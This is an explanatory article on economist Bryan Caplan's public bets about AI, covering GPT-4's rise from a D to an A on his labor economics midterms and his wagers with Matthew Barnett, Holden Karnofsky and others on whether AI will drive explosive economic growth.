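# Bryan Caplan on AI after GPT-4: what he conceded on capabilities and why he still doubts doom

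## Who Bryan Caplan is and how he uses bets

Bryan Caplan, born in 1971, is an American economist and a professor at George Mason University in Virginia. He is a libertarian, and in much of his writing he argues for less public spending and far looser rules on immigration and housing. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), he argues that voters hold systematically biased beliefs about economics and that democracies choose bad policies as a result. In *The Case Against Education* (2018), he argues that schooling mainly certifies students' intelligence and diligence to employers and adds little to students' skills. Caplan blogged at EconLog, the blog of the economics website Econlib, from 2005 to 2022, according to *About the Blog*. Since then he has written his own blog and newsletter, Bet On It.

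When Caplan thinks someone is exaggerating, he offers to bet, and he publishes the terms and the result. He has bet against artificial intelligence wiping out humanity by 2030, against it mastering his economics exams by 2029, and against it setting off explosive economic growth. In March 2023, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 earned an A on one of those exams, and Caplan conceded that he had badly misjudged the speed of progress. How much that concession should affect his other views on AI depends partly on what his bets can show about his beliefs.

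### Why he bets in public

In *What's In the Name?*, his opening post for Bet On It in March 2022, Caplan gave three reasons for betting. A bet forces both sides to replace a vague claim with a precise one. It then shows whether they really disagree. Over many years, a list of settled bets also lets outsiders judge whose predictions deserve attention.

An essayist could do the first of these without betting, but Caplan thinks essayists seldom bother, because exaggeration is more fun and has no penalty. His example is a London homeowner who says immigrants have ruined the city but keeps an expensive house there. An honest version of the complaint might be that immigration has made London 2% worse for this homeowner, which is credible but dull. Having to bet money pushes people toward this more modest kind of claim.

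Two other economists, Tyler Cowen and Noah Smith, objected that a person's investments reveal beliefs better than any bet does. A bet is one small asset among many, and it may simply insure against some other risk. A homeowner who expects house prices to rise, for example, may bet that they will fall, so that the payout offsets some of the loss if they do. Caplan answered them in 2013, in Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*. He argued that nobody can work out a stranger's views on economic policy from their portfolio, and that most people leave their investments alone for years while their opinions change. Since ordinary people keep their beliefs and their money mentally separate, he thought the way to learn what someone thinks about inflation is to ask for a bet on inflation. He called betting "the gold standard of belief revelation." Bet On It's *What Does the Betting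 Norm Tax?* adds that an index fund is a wager on economic policy, the resilience of the economy and the price of risk all at once, while a bet can isolate a single question.

That seems right for accepted bets. Caplan also reads a good deal into refusals, which is harder to defend. He calls a normal person who won't put up money "shifty as a weasel." A contributor to Econlib compared such challenges to boys daring another boy to pull a girl's ponytail. The boy who refuses may be afraid, or he may just be kind. The economist Julian Simon also had an argument for a well-known refusal. He had won a famous bet against the biologist Paul Ehrlich over whether resources would become scarcer and more expensive. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered him a long list of new bets, and Simon turned them all down. He explained, as Bet On It's *Truth Serum* recounts, that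 the new terms did not measure human well-being, which was what his claims had been about.

### Twenty-three wins

By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Caplan had won all 23 of his public bets that had come due. He gave the same figure in an April 2023 interview with The Guardian, *This economist won every bet he made on the future*. The stakes were mostly small. His *My Complete Bet Inventory* lists $20 on France, Germany and Italy keeping the euro through 2010, and $200 against $1 that the libertarian congressman Ron Paul would not be the next US president.

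Caplan came closest to losing a bet over the European Union. The commentator Mark Steyn had written that a forecast of the EU's collapse by 2020 was, if anything, cautious. On Econlib in April 2008, Caplan offered to bet Steyn $100 at even odds that no member country with more than 10 million people would officially withdraw before January 1, 2020. Steyn and Caplan's fellow blogger David Henderson both accepted. When Britain voted to leave in 2016, Steyn declared victory and friends advised Caplan to pay. He refused because a vote to leave is not an official withdrawal. Britain officially left on January 31, 2020, a month after the deadline, so Caplan won.

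Caplan wrote in Econlib's *I Win My EU Bet* (2020) that he "clearly got lucky," though he also noted that the EU had come nowhere near collapse. Steyn paid and granted that Caplan had won fairly. The two men had disagreed about whether the EU would collapse, but their bet depended on a date in a legal process. Some readers on Bet On It still argue about whether one large country leaving was a sensible proxy for collapse.

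Caplan puts little weight on any single bet. In *What a Bet Shows*, published on Bet On It when he had won 14 bets, he compared one bet to a tennis match, which the weaker player may win, and a long record to a tennis ranking, which reflects skill. The economist Scott Sumner, writing on Econlib when Caplan had won 20, was impressed but discounted the record somewhat, because most of the positions looked sensible to him and he guessed that he would have won about 16 of the 20 himself. Someone with an 80% chance of winning each of 20 independent bets would win them all roughly once in 87 tries, so on Sumner's estimate Caplan was either unusually good or quite lucky.

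A better explanation for Caplan's record is that he chooses his opponents. In *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, the statistician Andrew Gelman credited him with good judgment about which bets to take: people bring him strong, unrealistic opinions and he turns them into wagers. If he had a 95% chance of winning each of his 23 bets, he would win all of them about three times in ten. Finding 23 people willing to take the wrong side of such bets, mostly at even money, takes real skill, but it is a different skill from forecasting hard questions. One of Gelman's readers added that Caplan has never reported how many bets he turned down.

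The count also excludes unresolved bets. One of these, on global temperatures, was already going against him in January 2020. That month, he posted his full list of bets on Econlib (2020) and predicted that he would "almost surely" lose one eventually.

### Two rules of thumb

Caplan told The Guardian, "I'm almost always betting against drama." In *Why I Think I Win My Bets* (2016), he credited his success to two habits. First, he starts from long-run averages and treats the latest news as a distraction. Before betting Cowen on American unemployment, for example, he looked at the figures back to 1948 and assumed the future would resemble them. Second, he looks for people who take their own hyperbole literally, especially those who think that this time is different.

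Caplan brought both habits to AI. In January 2023, just after ChatGPT earned a D on his latest labor economics midterm, his post *AI Bet!* announced a bet with Matthew Barnett, a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, that AI would not be earning A's on his exams by 2029. His first reason was a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar past cases. He wrote that new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver at least 95% of the time. His second was what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the focusing illusion, that nothing matters as much as it seems to while you are thinking about it. Caplan thought enthusiasm for AI looked more like "a mass hysteria than a sensible reaction."

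Caplan's 95% figure is a rough impression. He listed no technologies and did not define underdelivering, and a different choice of cases would give a different number. The focusing illusion has a similar weakness, since it is a reason to discount excitement but doesn't show by how much. Kahneman's maxim would have applied just as well to people thinking hard about electricity, which did turn out to be very important.

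A reader of the post objected that someone who follows the base rate will always predict "no" and be right at least 95% of the time, but will miss every transformative technology "until it's too obvious to ignore." That makes the rule useless to anyone trying to spot a breakthrough slightly early.

Another reader in the same discussion on Bet On It replied that this misuses base rates. A base rate is a starting estimate that evidence should then change. For example, a 5% chance that a new technology delivers means odds of 19 to 1 against. If AI then does something ten times as likely to come from a technology that will deliver as from one that won't, the odds shorten to 19 to 10 against, or a chance of about 34%. If it were 19 times as likely, the odds would be even. The first reader accepted the method and said that AI's recent progress was already far more than enough to overcome 19 to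 1.

So the dispute is about how strong the evidence was in January 2023. Caplan focused on the poor grade, a D, which fitted his picture of an overhyped product. Several of his readers focused instead on how recently no program could have taken the exam at all. Base rates don't help much in deciding which fact deserves more weight. His betting record doesn't settle it either. He had built it almost entirely on cases where the world carried on much as before, so it didn't show how quickly he would recognize an exception.

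### How to read a bet

The terms of a bet carry information about what each side believes, and a little algebra gets it out. Suppose you stake an amount S to win an amount W provided some event does *not* happen, and call the probability of the event p. You gain W with probability 1 − p and lose S with probability p, so your expected gain is

(1 − p) × W − p × S.

This equals zero when

p = W / (S + W).

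That value is the break-even probability. If you think the event is less likely than that, the bet looks profitable to you. Your opponent should think it's more likely.

In an invented example, Ann stakes $300 against Ben's $100 that a bridge will not close this year. The break-even probability of closure is 100 / (300 + 100), or 25%. If Ann puts the chance of closure at 10%, she expects to gain 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $300 = $60. If Ben puts it at 40%, he expects to gain 0.4 × $300 − 0.6 × $100 = $60. Both want the bet, and each thinks the other is making a mistake by taking it.

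The terms of a bet show an outsider only that one person's probability is below the break-even point and the other's is above it. Ann would take the same bet whether she thought the chance of closure was 1% or 24%. Caplan's EU bet was at even money, so taken alone it committed him only to the view that a large country was less than 50% likely to leave by 2020. The Ron Paul bet was far more informative, because risking $200 to win $1 implies a probability below 1/201, about half of one percent. Taking a bet also doesn't mean endorsing the claim that started the argument. Caplan acknowledged in Econlib that Henderson had made no extreme predictions about the EU and simply thought the terms were generous.

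All of this assumes that bettors care mainly about the money. A reader on Bet On It argued that they almost never do, because prestige matters far more to them than stakes of this size. Suppose you think an event has a 20% chance of happening, and someone offers to put up $410 against your $100 if you bet that it will. You would gain $2 on average, but four times in five you would have to concede defeat in public to someone who will enjoy it. Most people would decline, and an observer would wrongly conclude that they thought the chance was below 20%. Bets can also mislead in the opposite direction, when someone takes a bet they expect to lose money on to get attention or make a point. The reader still thought bets were useful for making people agree on what would count as being wrong.

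Caplan is good evidence for this objection. After the EU bet, he admitted he had spent far too much of the previous two years worrying about his perfect record and checking election odds. The money at stake, $100 from Steyn and whatever Henderson had put up, was too little to make a professor worry that much.

Interest and the risk of default also complicate long bets, especially when one side pays in advance. Suppose you pay $100 today and will receive $200 in ten years unless some event happens first. Ignoring interest, you are risking $100 to gain $100, so the break-even probability is 50%. But $100 invested at 5% a year would grow to about $163, so the bet is the better choice only if you think the event has less than about a 19% chance. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that your opponent dies, goes broke or just doesn't pay, the promised $200 is worth $180 on average, and the threshold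 drops below 10%. The same terms can therefore imply very different beliefs, depending on the interest rate and how much the bettors trust each other.

Caplan's bets on the end of the world have this form, since he pays first and collects only if humanity is still around. He made the first in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI pessimist, and a second in 2026. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) called the second a much better deal because it would double his money in under four years instead of twelve. Doubling in twelve years is a return of about 6% a year, and doubling in four is about 19%.

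## The exam bet: from a D to an A in three months

Caplan's bet with Matthew Barnett began with a test he ran to settle an argument with friends. In late 2022 Tyler Cowen was sending him many emails praising ChatGPT, and another economist, Alex Tabarrok, assured him that existing AI could already beat most of their economics students. In *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, Caplan described giving ChatGPT the midterm from his Fall 2022 labor economics class. He predicted a C-, the grade he gives students who repeat relevant slogans without understanding much.

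The exam has six statements to mark true or false, worth 10 points each, 8 of them for the explanation. Two longer questions are worth 20 points each. On the generous curve, 60 points out of 100 earn an A, 45 a B, 35 a C and 25 a D. ChatGPT got 31 points, which is a D.

Caplan concluded that Tabarrok was wrong, and he suspected AI enthusiasts of showing only the best output. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E had also disappointed him, because it couldn't draw even simple panels for his next graphic novel. ChatGPT amazed him only a little, mostly by trying to answer almost anything.

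The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared this reaction to dismissing a chess-playing horse because it wins only three games in ten. Caplan replied that he would be taking victory laps if one of his children had written ChatGPT, but he couldn't get excited about it for now. He was judging it against its fans' claims. Barnett sided with Aaronson and compared ChatGPT with earlier programs instead. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, he recalled that ten years earlier an AI usually couldn't give a coherent answer to an economics exam question, let alone a correct one. If Barnett was right, the grades would soon rise, so he offered Caplan a bet on future exams.

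### The terms

By January 30, 2029, Caplan must give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice and grade the answers as if a student had written them. The AI gets one attempt at each exam. Barnett wins if it earns an A or A- on at least five of the six. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, or to another economist both men accept, who can exclude the exam and replace it with the next most recent one. If the referee excludes more than four exams, the bet is canceled and Barnett gets his money back. If either man dies or can't carry out the terms, Caplan's heirs keep the money.

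The stakes are less clear. Each man nominally risks $500, but Barnett paid his in January 2023. If the AI passes, Caplan "owes" Barnett $500, but the terms don't specify whether he also returns the prepaid $500. If he doesn't, Barnett can at best get his own money back six years later, so he would have had no financial reason to bet. If Caplan does return it, Barnett collects $1,000. The prepaid $500, invested at 5% a year, would have grown to about $670 by then, so on this reading the bet makes sense for Barnett if he thinks the AI has more than a 67% chance of passing.

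Caplan added that the terms already compensated Barnett for expected inflation. Two months later he said that high inflation was reducing the value of what he would have to repay. Both statements can be true if inflation ran higher than the two men expected, but they left several readers unsure whether the bet was at even odds, or adjusted for inflation at all.

### The retest

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and a reader named Collin Gray ran the same midterm on it for Caplan. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. Barnett ran the exam separately and, trying to match Caplan's strict grading, gave GPT-4 a 66. GPT-4's answers differed somewhat between the two runs.

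| Question | ChatGPT, graded by Caplan | GPT-4, graded by Caplan | GPT-4, graded by Barnett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackouts and the demand for labor (10) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Paul Krugman on productivity and job losses (10) | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Licensing car mechanics (10) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Steven Landsburg on who gains from open borders (10) | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Credit markets and staying in school (10) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
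| College completion and the return to education (10) | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Inflation and the minimum wage (20) | 6 | 17 | 8 |
| Immigration and comparative advantage (20) | 7 | 15 | 9 |
| **Total (100)** | **31** | **73** | **66** |

Just under half of the improvement in the grades Caplan gave came from the two long questions. One was about what happens to low-skilled workers if inflation keeps eroding a fixed minimum wage. ChatGPT answered that employers would want fewer of them, which is backwards, since their labor is getting cheaper. GPT-4 answered that employment might rise, but it lost three points for confusing a change in demand with a change in the quantity demanded.

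Both models did worst on the licensing question, which was whether car mechanics' wages will definitely rise if the government starts licensing mechanics without improving their work. Caplan says yes, because licensing keeps some people out of the trade and leaves fewer mechanics available at any given wage. Customers want repairs as much as before, so the wage goes up.

Suppose, for example, that at an hourly wage of w dollars, customers will hire 100 − w mechanics and w people want the job. These numbers are equal at $50, with 50 mechanics working. If licensing then shuts out ten would-be mechanics at every wage, only w − 10 are available. Setting 100 − w equal to w − 10 gives a wage of $55, with 45 mechanics working.

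ChatGPT answered that licensing might increase the supply of mechanics, and Caplan gave it no points. GPT-4 correctly wrote that licensing can restrict supply, but it still answered "false," on the grounds that customers may refuse to pay more for work of the same quality. Some of them will refuse, which is why the number of mechanics falls from 50 to 45. But the demand curve already includes that reluctance, so the reluctance can't also keep the wage at $50.

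GPT-4 may also have lost some points because of the question's wording. A reader of Barnett's post objected to "definitely," since a license that is easy to get might not keep anyone out. GPT-4's answer in Barnett's run had included the same possibility. Another reader tried variations of the question and found that GPT-4 answered correctly once "almost certainly" replaced "definitely."

The true-or-false format also handicapped GPT-4. A language model produces its answer a piece at a time, so when the verdict comes first, it has to give its verdict before working through the question. On the credit markets question, GPT-4 opened with "false" in Caplan's run and scored 4, while in Barnett's run it opened with "true" and scored 10. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that students get scratch paper, and recommended having GPT-4 list the relevant points and draw inferences from them before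 giving a verdict.

### A fresh exam

Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had seen the answers. He had posted the whole exam and his suggested answers in January, and a model trained on that post could repeat them. Knowledgeable friends told him that GPT-4's training data didn't include anything so recent. GPT-4's mistakes support this claim, since it got the licensing question wrong even though Caplan's post gave the answer as "true".

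To settle the matter, Caplan used a new midterm from Econ 309, a class on economic problems and public policies that he was teaching for the first time. No earlier exams for it existed. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, where 50 was enough for an A, and beat every student. Caplan reported the result on April 3, 2023, in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

One question required a cost-benefit calculation. A population will lose 1,000,000 life-years to a pandemic if the government does nothing and 200,000 if it acts decisively, but acting lowers everyone's quality of life by 1% for a year. The task was to find how large the population must be before acting does more harm than good. Acting saves 800,000 life-years but takes away the equivalent of 0.01 life-years per person, so the harm equals the benefit at 800,000 / 0.01, or 80 million people. GPT-4 set this up correctly and got full marks.

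GPT-4 got its lowest score, 10 out of 15, on a question about whether effective altruists, who try to do the most good per dollar, should fund a universal basic income or an experiment with one. It wrote that an experiment could produce valuable data. Caplan took off points because he thought the real purpose of such an experiment would be to convince supporters that the policy is misguided. Despite this answer, he compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who would not believe in the resurrection until he had touched the wounds.

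### What Caplan conceded

Caplan had already conceded most of the argument in March, after the first retest. He wrote that he wouldn't have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in three years and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. An A after three months was far outside that range. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. He refused to concede the bet, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck.

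We can use Caplan's forecasts to estimate how far he moved. If an AI in 2029 has an independent 50% chance of getting an A on each of six exams, seven of the 64 equally likely patterns of results contain at least five A's, so Barnett has about an 11% chance of winning. Caplan's original expectations therefore implied that he had roughly an 89% chance of winning.

For Caplan's own chance to fall to about 11%, the AI's chance of an A on each exam has to be around 90%:

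6 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1 + 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.89.

So in three months he went from expecting a 50% chance of an A on each exam to expecting a 90% chance. Real exams aren't independent, since a model that can handle one will probably handle the next, but he had clearly reversed his view of who would win. That is a big change after a single retest for someone who treats the latest news as a distraction.

Caplan gave up his prediction but kept the rule behind it, calling GPT-4 "the exception that proves the rule." This is consistent, because his 95% base rate for disappointing technologies allows for exceptions. The concession therefore didn't commit him to being less skeptical about the next dramatic claim, even one about AI.

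### How good the evidence was

Caplan graded all three exams knowing that an AI had written the answers. He admitted after the first that he might be biased, and readers suggested mixing the AI's exam in with students' exams. The possible bias casts more doubt on the D than on the A's, because in January he was a declared skeptic grading something he thought people were overselling. By March, a high grade put his $500 and his perfect betting record at risk, but he still gave one. Barnett, who stood to gain from a high grade, gave seven points less than Caplan did.

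Barnett's and Caplan's grades on individual questions show how much discretion a grader has. On immigration, GPT-4 wrote nearly the same answer in both runs, and Barnett gave it 9 points out of 20 while Caplan gave it 15. In the answer's example, an American and a Mexican worker together make 4 units of steel and 2.5 meals if each splits an hour between the two tasks, and 7 units of steel and 2 meals if they specialize. The example is incomplete because specializing produces fewer meals, and whether it is a gain depends on what meals are worth in steel. Caplan took nothing off for that, so his grade here shows no sign of bias against GPT-4.

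GPT-4 also had an advantage on questions about what a particular author had written, because a student may struggle to remember readings that a language model has absorbed along with much of the internet. It got full marks on the Krugman and Landsburg questions. One reader corrected for this by replacing those two scores with GPT-4's average on the other four true-or-false questions, 5.25. That lowers the total from 73 to 63.5, which is still narrowly an A.

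The Econ 309 exam drew similar but louder complaints. Readers called its questions loaded, and a commenter on the post *ChatGPT fails economics* on economist Steven Landsburg's blog described the exam as a test of regurgitating Caplan's politics. Two of the six questions do ask what Caplan thinks. But GPT-4 scored 25 out of 30 on those two and 49 out of 60 on the rest, so leaving them out changes its score by less than a percentage point. Knowing Caplan's opinions would also have helped on some of the other questions, including the one on basic income.

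Landsburg's own exam is a more serious challenge. Landsburg, the author Caplan's midterm asks about, teaches at the University of Rochester. He assembled the exam from nine questions on recent finals in his second-year course. He reported in *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023) that in April 2023 the older ChatGPT scored 0 out of 90 and GPT-4 scored 4.

In one of his questions, a monopolist sells an apple and a competitive industry sells a pear at the same price, and you like them equally. Which should you buy if you care about the gain to society as a whole? Competitive firms sell at marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, while a monopolist charges more than that. Since the prices are equal, the apple must be cheaper to produce, so buying it uses fewer resources. GPT-4 picked the pear, recalling the standard lesson that competitive markets are efficient and monopolies aren't, and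 missed that the equal prices made the apple the better choice.

Landsburg's exam had problems. He accidentally left a condition out of one question, and his own answer to it contained an arithmetic mistake. He also gave no credit for correct work on material students should know before taking the course. But some of GPT-4's errors were bad by any standard, such as writing that a monopolist maximizes profit by charging marginal cost.

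The older model did well on an easier exam. In *ChatGPT has Aced the Test of Understanding in College Economics*, Geerling, Mateer and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a standardized American test of introductory economics. It ranked in the 91st percentile for microeconomics and the 99th for macroeconomics, compared with students who had just finished an introductory course. ChatGPT's performance therefore ranged from completely hopeless, to a D, to near the top of the class, depending on the exam.

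This weakens Caplan's January argument against Tabarrok, because a D on one professor's midterm is little evidence of how ChatGPT compares with economics students in general. It also complicates his reversal. Using the same exam and grader was a good way to measure progress, and the score more than doubled. But the same model change raised the score on Landsburg's exam only from 0 to 4, and Landsburg concluded that his students could stop worrying about AI overtaking them anytime soon. Caplan's exam happened to be of a difficulty that made GPT-4's improvement easy to see, and without it he might have stayed a skeptic longer.

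### Where the bet stands

By April 2023, GPT-4 had earned A's on two of Caplan's exams. Barnett needs A's on five of the six most recent, so the bet was still open when a Guardian interviewer suggested to Caplan that an AI had already met its terms. Caplan did agree that losing was "a reasonable forecast." That July, while announcing another bet in *Explosive Growth Bet*, he wrote that Barnett would probably beat him. There is no sign that he has conceded or paid since. He has until January 30, 2029, and waiting costs him nothing because he already holds Barnett's $500.

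Caplan still has some hope of winning, partly because he writes the exams. One reader valued his side of the bet at up to 20 cents on the dollar, or 30 if Caplan stopped asking what particular authors think. Others thought his exams were idiosyncratic enough to trip up even a strong economist who hadn't taken the class. But Tabarrok can throw out an unfair exam, which limits how much Caplan could tilt the questions in his own favor.

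AI can now do economics work much harder than a midterm. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) discusses the Council of Economic Advisers, the White House's in-house economic think tank, which he chaired under President Obama. It has a staff of about 35, and he believes about ten people with AI could now do most of what it did in his time. He thinks AI could do 95% of his job there as a junior staffer in the 1990s, which was mainly short analyses, memos and drafts of reports. He has also built a system that turns a short prompt into a decent economics paper in two to ten hours. Furman still wants people for meetings, the press and Congress, and former colleagues have disputed his judgment. But explaining why a license raises mechanics' wages is much easier than writing a paper, and Barnett would very likely win if Caplan ran the six exams today.

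## Growth and jobs: why Caplan expects a slow effect

Since GPT-4 earned its first A on an economics exam, Caplan has twice bet against AI dramatically changing the economy. In July 2023 he made a second bet with Barnett, on gross world product (GWP), the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. He later made another with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. That bet covers economic collapse as well as rapid growth. In both bets, Caplan holds that a very capable AI could still need decades to transform the economy.

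### Thirty percent in a year

Barnett wins if inflation-adjusted gross world product exceeds 130% of its previous peak in any year before January 1, 2043. Caplan then owes him the current value of $2,000 of S&P 500 stock bought at the closing price on July 27, 2023. Otherwise, Barnett owes Caplan the value of $500 of the same stock. If either man dies first, the bet is canceled.

Caplan is risking $2,000 of stock to win $500 of it, so the break-even probability is 500 / (2,000 + 500), or 20%.

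An increase of 30% is about nine years of growth at 3% in a single year. Measuring from the previous peak also keeps a recovery from counting as a boom. If a disaster cut GWP from 100 to 70 and it then recovered to 95, growth that year would be 36%, but Barnett wouldn't win because GWP would still be below its previous peak.

Caplan explained that the stakes are in stock because $2,000 in cash would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett turned out to be right. Stock prices should rise at least roughly with the economy, so the prize keeps some of its value. The odds in dollars therefore differ from the odds in stock. If stocks reached ten times their 2023 price after explosive growth but only four times without it, Barnett would win $20,000 or lose $2,000, and his break-even probability in dollars would be only 9%. The 20% figure is right if he values a share equally in both cases, which is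 plausible because an extra dollar matters less to someone who has become much richer.

Barnett had already made a similar bet with Ted Sanders at the same odds, but in that one he also wins if world energy consumption jumps by 30%. Caplan's version has no energy condition, so it is slightly harder for Barnett to win.

### Why Barnett expects a boom

Barnett argues that AI workers can multiply much faster than human ones. Raising and educating a person takes about twenty years, while copying software takes almost no time and manufacturers can keep making more computers. The new AI workers can also do research that improves AI while their numbers grow. Barnett accepts that physical limits would eventually stop the acceleration, but thinks this might happen only at growth rates far above today's.

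An invented example shows how this could produce 30% growth. Suppose a machine costs $20,000 and does $20,000 worth of work a year. If its owner spends 35% of that income on new machines, and 5% of the machines wear out each year, the number of machines grows by 30% a year. A human workforce can't expand like this, however much its employers earn. But the calculation holds only if each new machine does work as valuable as the last one's, which Caplan doubts.

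### Bottlenecks

Caplan thinks Barnett has fallen for the focusing illusion. He argues that even the best technology faces hundreds of bottlenecks, including scarce resources, slow distribution, missing complementary technologies and, above all, politics. Builders can wait a decade for permits, and he thinks regulators have stifled nuclear power for eight decades without banning it. He expects AI to meet the same kind of resistance.

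Bottlenecks can severely limit growth. Suppose a power plant takes ten years, five for permits and five for design and construction. If AI makes design and construction a hundred times faster, the plant still takes just over five years. The same thing can happen across a whole economy. If half of it can't grow at all, the other half has to grow by 60% in a year to raise the total by 30%.

Caplan gave a fuller version of the argument in a 2023 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization focused on global problems. He said that electricity took about 30 years to start living up to its potential. About 80 years passed between the first telephone call and the first transatlantic telephone cable, and before the cable, transatlantic callers had to use a radio link with very little capacity. He also cited research by the economist Charles Jones suggesting that the same amount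 of progress now takes roughly ten times as many researchers as it once did.

The research on ideas can be used for or against Caplan's forecast of a slow effect. If progress needs ever more researchers, growth should slow as the world runs out of them, but a technology that supplies millions of researchers would be unusually valuable. Electricity and telephones are imperfect comparisons for AI, because neither could help design its own improvements or plan its own installation.

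Caplan conceded more in this interview than his blog post suggests. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether computers might be able to do the mental work of ten billion smart adults by 2060, Caplan said it wouldn't shock him. He also agreed that growth could be massive if humans were no longer a bottleneck. But he doesn't expect that to happen by 2035 or even 2060, because people will still control the legal system and can keep technologies from being used. So he and Barnett disagree more about how much people will let AI do than about what it will be able to do.

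This makes it odd that Caplan's post asked how GWP could "more than double in a year." Barnett needs less than a third of that increase, and only once. Permits are a strong argument against doubling world output in a year, which would take an enormous amount of construction, but a weaker one against 30% growth, some of which could come from software or from running existing factories better.

### Can AI talk its way past the regulators?

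Caplan calls it an "absurd fantasy" that a sufficiently clever AI could persuade regulators to approve everything. Regulators could ask their own AI how to resist persuasion, and he thinks there is a limit to how persuasive any being can ever be. He told 80,000 Hours that no intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself.

Caplan is surely right that persuasion has a limit, but that doesn't show where the limit is. Persuading a planning department to approve a data center is much easier than using ten words to persuade a man to kill himself, which is about as hard as persuasion gets. Developers already win these approvals with lawyers, tax revenue and patience.

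A reader of Caplan's post offered a simpler reply, that nobody would have to persuade every regulator in the world. If one large country let AI companies build what they liked, other countries would have to follow or fall behind.

This is a good objection, but the boom would take years to raise world growth enough. Suppose a permissive country starts with 10% of world output and grows at 50% a year, while everyone else grows at 3%. In the first year, world output rises by less than 8%. But the permissive country's share keeps increasing, and world growth passes 30% in the eighth year. For Barnett to win this way, the boom would have to start by 2035, though it could start later if other countries copied the policy.

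Nuclear power suggests that countries don't automatically copy a successful early adopter. Caplan told 80,000 Hours that Sweden switched to nuclear power remarkably quickly and was on track to rely on it almost entirely, but reversed course after accidents abroad. Sweden's early success shows that a willing government can move fast, but it didn't force other countries to follow, and Swedish voters could still undo it. AI might create much stronger pressure, since a country that fell far behind would lose military power as well as cheap electricity.

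### What history and models add

Wiblin also argued from a base rate of his own. Growth was very slow among hunter-gatherers, about ten times faster among farmers, and about ten times faster again after industrialization, so perhaps another jump is due. Caplan said that predicting a new era from so few earlier ones was "pretty crazy," and compared it to a Russian economist's theory of 70-year economic waves, which rested on three observations. He added that the internet had already transformed daily life without changing growth rates much. Even if official figures understate growth by a percentage point a year, as he believes, the correction is far smaller than a tenfold increase.

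One side of the debate in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection* argues more modestly from the same history that past accelerations, together with the double-digit growth of China, South Korea and other East Asian economies, are enough to make world growth of about 20% worth considering. The East Asian cases show that factories, cities and governments can cope with very rapid change. But those countries were mostly adopting technologies that richer ones had already developed, which the world as a whole cannot do.

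Formal models don't settle the matter either. Epoch AI, where Barnett worked when he made the exam bet, has concluded that explosive growth could occur in a wider range of scenarios than it once thought. In its model, the best level of investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion commitment for OpenAI's Stargate data-center project. That could mean the world is badly underinvesting, or that the model leaves out much of what Caplan expects to slow AI's effect. Epoch AI acknowledges that no model can include every bottleneck, but warns that someone who keeps adding them until the model predicts normal growth may just be choosing the result.

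Caplan's expectations aren't unusual among economists. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%.

### Feast or famine

Karnofsky thinks AI will change the world economy dramatically, but he is undecided whether the change will be good or bad. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a wager that covers both possibilities. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, real gross world product is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. The bet breaks even if Karnofsky's chance of winning is 1,000 / (5,000 + 1,000), or about 17%.

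For output to quadruple in 20 years, it has to grow at an average rate g where

(1 + g)²⁰ = 4, so g = 4^(1/20) − 1 ≈ 7.2% a year.

At 3% a year, output would grow by only about 80% over the same period. But Karnofsky can win without a one-year spike in growth. If the world economy grew at 3% a year until 2039 and then at 21% a year for five years, he would win and Barnett would lose. If it instead grew by 30% in one year and 3% in each of the other nineteen, output would be about 2.3 times its 2024 level, so Barnett could win and Karnofsky lose.

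The "famine" part of the bet covers any catastrophe that halves world output. Karnofsky has AI in mind, but the terms don't require AI to be the cause, so a nuclear war or a terrible pandemic would also count. He believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period.

Caplan also judges the bet, and he has to decide whether it is "plausible" that output crossed either line, even if official statistics show otherwise. Karnofsky's example is a fleet of AIs building on a huge scale in outer space for reasons of their own. Statisticians might leave that out of GWP because no human buys it, but Caplan has agreed to count it. Plausibility is a low standard, which helps Karnofsky, but his opponent is the one applying it. If either man dies, no money is owed, but a backup judge will still name a winner. The first backup is Alex Tabarrok, who also referees the exam bet.

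The payments rise with consumer prices rather than with the stock market. Karnofsky would receive his $5,000 in a world either so rich that the money hardly mattered or so damaged that he might struggle to collect it. If he cares about the money, he should want a chance of winning well above 17%. More likely, both men mainly want their disagreement on record.

### A larger bet on a shorter deadline

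In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll organized a much larger bet, which does not involve Caplan. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the optimists win if, by the end of 2033, real US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on the optimists' side, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Moll staked $40,000 against them, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000.

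| | Barnett bet | Karnofsky bet | Moll bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the optimists or pessimists about AI's impact need | World output 30% above its previous peak | World output at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | US output per person 15% above its previous peak |
| Deadline | January 1, 2043 | End of 2044 | End of 2033 |
| Skeptics' stake | $2,000 of stock | $5,000 | $240,000 |
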